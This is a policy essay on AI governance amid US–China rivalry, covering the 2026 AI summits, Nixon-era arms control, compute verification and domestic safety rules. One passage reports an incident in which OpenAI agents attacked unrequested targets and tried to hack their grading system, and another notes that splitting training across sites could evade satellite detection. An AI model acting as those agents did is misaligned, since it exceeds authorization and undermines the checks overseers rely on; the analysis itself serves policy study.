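### The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. Officials then planned talks for September, the first on AI between the two governments since Trump's return to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

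Late on 25 September the White House announced that the governments would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and open a communication channel for incidents. It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

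Neither government said which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments did not agree to limit training, admit inspectors or delay any model. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) notes that both leaders had rejected the American executives' calls for a slower pace. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that analysts valued the working groups more than any single result.

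Little of this became more specific in the next ten weeks:

- On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to slow development.
- A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.
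- On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.
- On 20 November Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

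Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Structural competition explains these terms fairly well, since neither side gave up anything that would affect its position. Bessent came close to saying this when he told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden had reached a similar understanding with Xi in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Two presidents with opposite AI policies obtained nearly the same promise, which suggests that almost any American president could have obtained it.

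The summit does not show that competition made a stronger agreement impossible. Neither leader is known to have offered a limit or an inspection, so neither had to refuse one. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Trump posted before the talks that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The result would have been the same whether the race prevented a stronger agreement or Trump did not want one.

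Bessent was also running the trade talks with China, and the AI channel came out of the same meetings. The Treasury's role therefore looks more like the reuse of an existing arrangement than a decision that it should handle AI emergencies. Officials were also bargaining over the channel. While Bessent promoted it, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Susie Wiles, who had shared Bessent's interest in oversight, left her post six weeks later. The channel rests on one cabinet member and has no public staff, so it could end if he resigns.

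The companies' influence is hardest to detect, because the terms place no burden on them. Babic and Wong, who compare AI to an assurance game, think much of the benefit of cooperation comes from avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the other side. An incident channel could provide some of that benefit without slowing anyone down, if the recipients respond.

### Germs and missile defenses

Richard Nixon made two weapons decisions that went much further than anything in the 2026 summits, and only one needed Soviet agreement.

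On 25 November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the United States had developed since the Second World War. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and confined research to defense. *A Farewell to Germs*, a 2002 article by the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker, traces the decision to Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, who asked in April for a review of the whole program. Public anger also mattered, after thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons were cheap and would mostly help poorer enemies. Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep the ability to use germ weapons.

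Nuclear weapons made it easy for Nixon to end the US biological weapons program. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," he said, according to the speechwriter William Safire. Rivalry with Moscow allowed the decision but did not require it, because four earlier presidents in the same position had kept the program. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who asked for the review that led to the decision, is the best candidate for an identifiable actor. Hubert Humphrey, whom Nixon beat in 1968, had long promoted arms control and would probably have accepted the same advice. Without a review, though, the Army would very likely have continued the program.

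In 1972 governments agreed to a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States still lost little by giving up its biological weapons, since it had never planned to rely on them.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, limited each country to two missile defense sites with 100 interceptors each. Neither country would have stopped building defenses on its own as easily as Nixon gave up biological weapons, because a rival with a good defense might one day attack without fear of retaliation.

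Three things had changed since Kosygin turned down Johnson's proposal to limit such defenses in 1967. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. Satellites could count launchers and large radars, and the treaty forbade interference with them. And the American program had lost political support at home, where the Senate had approved it by a single vote in 1969. Nixon wanted a Moscow summit before the 1972 election, and Kissinger settled much of the deal privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

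Structure mattered more here than in 1969, though Nixon and Kissinger probably decided the treaty's timing and scope. The treaty also had a standing commission to deal with complaints. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. The Soviets denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted through six presidencies until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker and Bush wanted a defense against countries such as North Korea.

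Frontier AI is more like missile defense than biological weapons, because both the American and Chinese governments expect it to be useful. A country that holds back alone may lose something it wants, so the conditions that led to the 1972 missile defense treaty matter more than those behind Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, as the gap between American and Soviet missile forces had by 1972. But the United States and China have not agreed on a way to verify compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with satellites, and Trump, unlike Nixon, has not asked for a treaty.

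### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. These weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Experts now have two years to write a text, and the governments have not settled whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

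The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a text, and the result will probably be about as weak as the most reluctant military power wants. Canada and other countries that wanted a stronger agreement on antipersonnel landmines left the same forum and negotiated a ban, which they signed in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

Recent withdrawals from the landmine ban are good evidence for structural competition. In 2025, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave. Their governments differed, but all five countries border Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly last for decades among states that feel safe, then fail once they felt threatened, which is when it would begin to matter. The landmine ban still held for most of its members, however, so a treaty can have value even if threatened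 states may abandon it.

### Can anyone check computing power?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work *The Manhattan Trap* draws on, think arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. This reason is more general than the usual objection to an AI treaty, which is that inspectors can count missiles but not software. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that meeting both requirements is hardest when a technology looks the same in military and civilian use and when a country uses it everywhere. AI fits that description so closely that Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

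They think a ban on superintelligence could still work, because a project of that kind would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. That is doubtful. The companies most likely to build superintelligence already train their commercial models in such data centres, and the difference between the next product and a forbidden project may be only a matter of size. Governments could set a limit on size instead, which is why most proposals concern chips:

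- Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres. An H200 chip uses up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide.
- Inspectors can visit the sites, and governments can keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards.
- Chips can report roughly where they are. If a chip answers a trusted server within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light.
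- Chips can store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist who set out this idea in 2023, proposed that inspectors compare the snapshots with the developer's own record of the training run.

Each of these methods has known gaps. Ten sites with 10,000 H200s each would use only 7 megawatts apiece, an ordinary amount for a commercial data centre, so developers who learned to train one model across many sites could avoid detection by satellite. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and add that better algorithms could make training runs smaller. Chips already in use lack the secure hardware that Shavit's method needs, and China makes its own chips. A chip register would also be incomplete from the start. If Megaspeed really shipped $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, about 250,000 chips could be missing from it, at roughly $30,000 each. A limit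 on training also does little about existing models, because anyone with a trained model's file can copy it.

Several imperfect checks can together catch most violations. If three methods each catch 40% of violations independently, together they catch 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, which is close to the 80% at which even the prisoner's dilemma becomes manageable. But the methods are less independent in practice, since a government that conceals a site's electricity use will also keep inspectors away from it.

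The chance of discovering a racer in time also matters. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build, and the United States could wait six years for the Soviets to admit that it was illegal. Finding a secret AI project after three months would leave time to respond if progress is steady, but perhaps not if AI has begun to speed up its own development.

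## What each explanation implies for restraint at home

A government that worries about frontier AI can act alone, without an international agreement. It can require tests, delay a release or refuse permission for a data centre. Whether that is sensible depends on what a rival gains in the meantime.

### The case against acting alone

Opponents of unilateral restraint argue that if one country slows down for safety, a rival will use the time to catch up. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance, who has warned that if America pauses for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who considers moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. If Vance and Hegseth are right, even a safety rule that works perfectly can make the country that adopts it less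 safe, because a less careful country will end up with the strongest AI.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. It would help only if three things were true:

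- Speed now produces a lead that rivals cannot soon close.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Getting there first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of rushing.

Abiri thinks all three premises are false. A country that drops its rules also gives the other a reason to drop its own, so both end up less safe. The premises are worth checking one at a time, because they may be false for a reporting rule and true for a long pause.

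### How long is the American lead?

Abiri's main evidence that leads are short comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The top American model led the top Chinese model by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China over that period, and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computation, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

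Recent estimates of the American lead vary widely:

- David Sacks put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.
- Graylin put it at two or three months that spring.
- A report by Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
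- Some analysts thought in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap to within weeks, as reported by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.
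- The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before Trump approved the H200 sales, inferred a lead of one to two years from the tenfold American advantage in computing power.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in general performance at only 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The next month, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported British and American government tests of the model's hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American lead is therefore larger if the government's main concern is cyberattacks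 rather than chatbots. None of these figures covers models that companies have built but not released.

Sacks cites the short lead as a reason not to regulate, while Abiri cites it as a reason to think deregulation gains little. Both inferences are reasonable, because a country whose lead lasts only months gains less by racing but also falls behind sooner if it slows down.

Abiri's case would be weaker if AI began to speed up its own development. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group relied partly on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to. If American companies made two months of progress,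 at the old pace, in each calendar month while Chinese companies made one, a six-month lead would become an 18-month lead after a year. This assumes that Chinese companies neither copy the results nor get the same speed-up, but the record so far suggests that they would do at least some of both.

### What a six-week delay delays

A country can use its lead to take precautions. If it is six months ahead, it can spend three months on safety tests and still be first. If rivals copy the leader and a third of its delay passes on to them, they are delayed by one month, so the leader loses two months of its lead instead of three.

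On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model estimated a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

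Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days. During those six weeks, Anthropic's researchers keep testing new methods with help from its existing models. The run that starts in January can use what they learn, so its model should be better than one started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

The group expects a different kind of delay to matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 14-day and 60-day waits on the AI Futures Project's model, where they delayed superintelligence by 37 and 126 days. The delays are longer than the waits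 because the rule applies again to each new model, but they are limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

The table compares these delays with a short and a long estimate of the American lead, assuming that American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not.

| Step | Modelled delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
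|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | 2–3% | about 1% |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 37 days | 41% | 14% |
| 60-day wait before each new model helps with research | 126 days | 138% | 46% |

The comparison is rough, because the first row concerns dangerous capabilities and the others concern superintelligence. But it explains why two people can agree that a 60-day wait is a good idea and disagree about whether the United States could wait alone without losing its lead. The wait would take up less than half of the longest lead Sacks described, but it would be longer than the lead Graylin described.

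Anthropic's six-week postponement barely reduced the country's lead, and by the same calculation it gained very little time. It may still have been worthwhile if the company used those weeks to make its model weights harder to steal.

Waiting long enough to solve the problem is much harder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) claims that an extra year or two, well spent, would greatly reduce the risk. But if American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, the United States could not take two years alone without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an international agreement. Lifland would still have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause because an authoritarian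 state might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI also slowed down alone, pausing training for two weeks after a hack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Companies have a good reason to prefer a common rule, because a company that waits alone can lose customers to an American competitor within weeks, long before competition from China matters. A law that made every American company wait would remove that risk, although the country would still lose some of its lead over China.

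### What safety rules cost

Most existing and proposed rules require large developers to publish safety plans, test for dangerous abilities, and report serious problems, which is much less than requiring them to wait. Astral Codex Ten estimated that such testing might cost a company $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a future model. People who work at AI companies thought 1% of the training cost was more realistic, once delay and extra staff were included. If an American company can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a rule that adds 2% to its costs reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times.

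The blog contrasts this with chip sales. It cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that large sales of advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. Anthropic, which favors chip controls, also says that the democracies' lead in computing power is the main thing they should avoid squandering. Someone who cared only about the size of the lead should therefore worry far more about chip sales than about safety tests. Sacks, who opposed safety rules and supported the sales, can answer that Chinese dependence on American chips matters more than a larger lead, but that answer doesn't support the claim that the country cannot spare 1%.

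Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. For example, a British program that let financial companies test products under supervision cut their approval time by 40%, and the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress changed the process. But both examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so they are less helpful for answering an AI company that opposes a new law because it would rather have no regulation.

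Some of Abiri's own evidence points the other way. Baidu had to hold back ERNIE Bot, its chatbot, for roughly six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. That is as long as some estimates of the entire American lead. Once the regulators had standardized the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. Reviews under a new rule may be slow at first and then get faster, which is a reason to set up the process before a dangerous model arrives.

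The claim that safety rules slow a country down is therefore weak for testing and disclosure requirements, but true of waiting periods, which are meant to slow companies down.

### Is it safer to get there first?

Abiri argues that a country without safety rules is exposed to hacking and disinformation now, to biological weapons in a few years, and eventually to AI that nobody controls. Because leads in AI are short, any dangerous ability that American companies create will soon reach other countries and criminals.

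Events in 2026 partly support this. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. An American company caused this accident, so an American rule could have reduced the danger. But an American rule cannot stop a Chinese model from attacking American banks, and it might leave the banks with weaker tools to defend themselves.

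Some safety measures also help a country stay ahead. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a thief might well be working for a rival state. If competition forced American policy, we would expect Washington to have required strong protection of weights years ago. Congress has passed no such law, and deadlock or companies' dislike of rules explains that better than rivalry does.

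The evidence supports the view that a country gains very little by dropping safety rules that impose little burden. This is narrower than Abiri's closing claim that the only way to win is not to play, because the evidence does not show that a long pause by one country would be safe.

### California and New York

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, which followed advice from a panel Newsom had set up in the wake of the veto. The new bill left out the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and most of the provisions that might have delayed a release. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It fines large developers up to $1 million for a violation.

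State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law and signed it that December. The signed act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

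Race arguments did not determine whether these laws passed. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate refused to bar state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order against such laws. Both governors had heard the argument that state rules would help China. Such arguments may have influenced what the laws contain, since both ended up asking mainly for disclosure. But the fear that companies would leave the state, which Lindblom's theory emphasizes, would have had the same effect. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes are plausible candidates for the identifiable actors behind these laws, because legislatures consider thousands of bills a year and somebody has to keep bringing one back.

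### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures about them. The measures were in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

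Biden and Trump had both ordered agencies to speed up data centre construction, citing American leadership. Local voters, who would live beside the buildings, were not persuaded. Structural competition does not predict how a town will vote, because a town is not competing with China and will not be blamed if the country falls behind.

These votes restrain AI only indirectly. A developer turned away by one town can apply to another, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. The refusals would matter more if they spread to the places with the most spare electricity. Even then, companies could build abroad, which would move the computing power without necessarily reducing it.

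### The European delay

The European Union went the other way. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

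The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to it. Race arguments probably mattered more here than in California. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in April the Commission published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. European companies had also asked for more time, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were not ready. Any one of these reasons could have been enough to bring about the delay.

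The delay is a weak example of a country giving up restraint on frontier AI. The postponed duties concern how people use AI in jobs, schools and public services, and the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun in August 2025. The delay may not help Europe catch up, either. The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and restrictive immigration and labor laws.

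### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, sets no binding federal safety standards.
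- The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers.

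Each explanation predicts something different about which parts will survive:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Structural competition | Congress may require testing and security, but not approval before release or limits on growth unless China accepts something similar, whichever party is in charge |
| Organizational routine | Congress gives the job to the Commerce Department, and the new regulator works much like the testing center already there |
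| Bureaucratic bargaining | The outcome depends on trades, such as safety rules in return for an override of state laws, and on which advisers have the president's attention |
| Industry capture | Liability and approval disappear, and an override of state laws that most large AI companies want appears |

All four explanations are consistent with a weak law, so a law's provisions are better evidence than its passage. Liability is probably the most informative provision. Making a company pay for harm to others would cost it money but barely slow its training, so rivalry with China gives Congress little reason to remove liability. Keeping the tests but dropping liability would be modest evidence of industry influence. A requirement for approval before release is less informative, because rivalry and the companies' interests both give Congress reasons to reject it.

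The proposals fit the routine explanation in one respect, since all three put the regulator in the department that now tests models. The administration may not agree with that placement. Scott Kupor, co-chair of Trump's AI task force, told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, and warned that rigid laws could quickly become obsolete. Kupor and other officials also think that outside audits and reports to company boards would put real legal pressure on companies, because securities law punishes those that mislead investors. Their views suggest the White House prefers something weaker than any of the three proposals.

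The companies do not all want the same thing from Congress. Amodei's November essay proposes risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies and a limit on how fast AI improves itself. These proposals resemble much of the SAFE AI Act, so if the act passed, Sacks could call it capture by Anthropic. But Amodei's five principles do not include liability, so anyone making that charge would have to explain why Anthropic wanted to be liable for its own models' actions, if it did.

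### Many places to act, many places to block

Within the United States, restraint has come most easily where many bodies can act without each other's permission. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 5% chance of passing a serious AI law in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A federal law needs the House, the Senate and the president. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three do is 0.5³, or 12.5%. These numbers are invented, and the states' decisions are not independent, because legislators copy each other and companies lobby in several capitals at once. But the difference is large enough to remain after substantial corrections.

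One state's rules can also affect the whole country. A safety plan that a company publishes for California is available to everyone, and few companies would train a separate model for one state. The effect is weaker for decisions that apply only in one place, such as refusing to allow a data centre.

The same division of power helps opponents, who can stop a federal bill by winning at any one stage. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In June, Trump ruled out a compulsory licence for models, and the MONITOR Act comes close to requiring one. Governors can also demand weaker terms, as Hochul did, and companies can threaten to move.

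Opponents of regulation face the same obstacles when they want a federal law of their own, as the industry found when it tried to override state AI laws. This makes existing state laws fairly durable, even though most national politicians talk about an AI race.

China's leaders could probably slow every Chinese developer within days, as they stopped Ant Group's public share offering in 2020. But if they did not want to, no province, court or ballot measure could make them.
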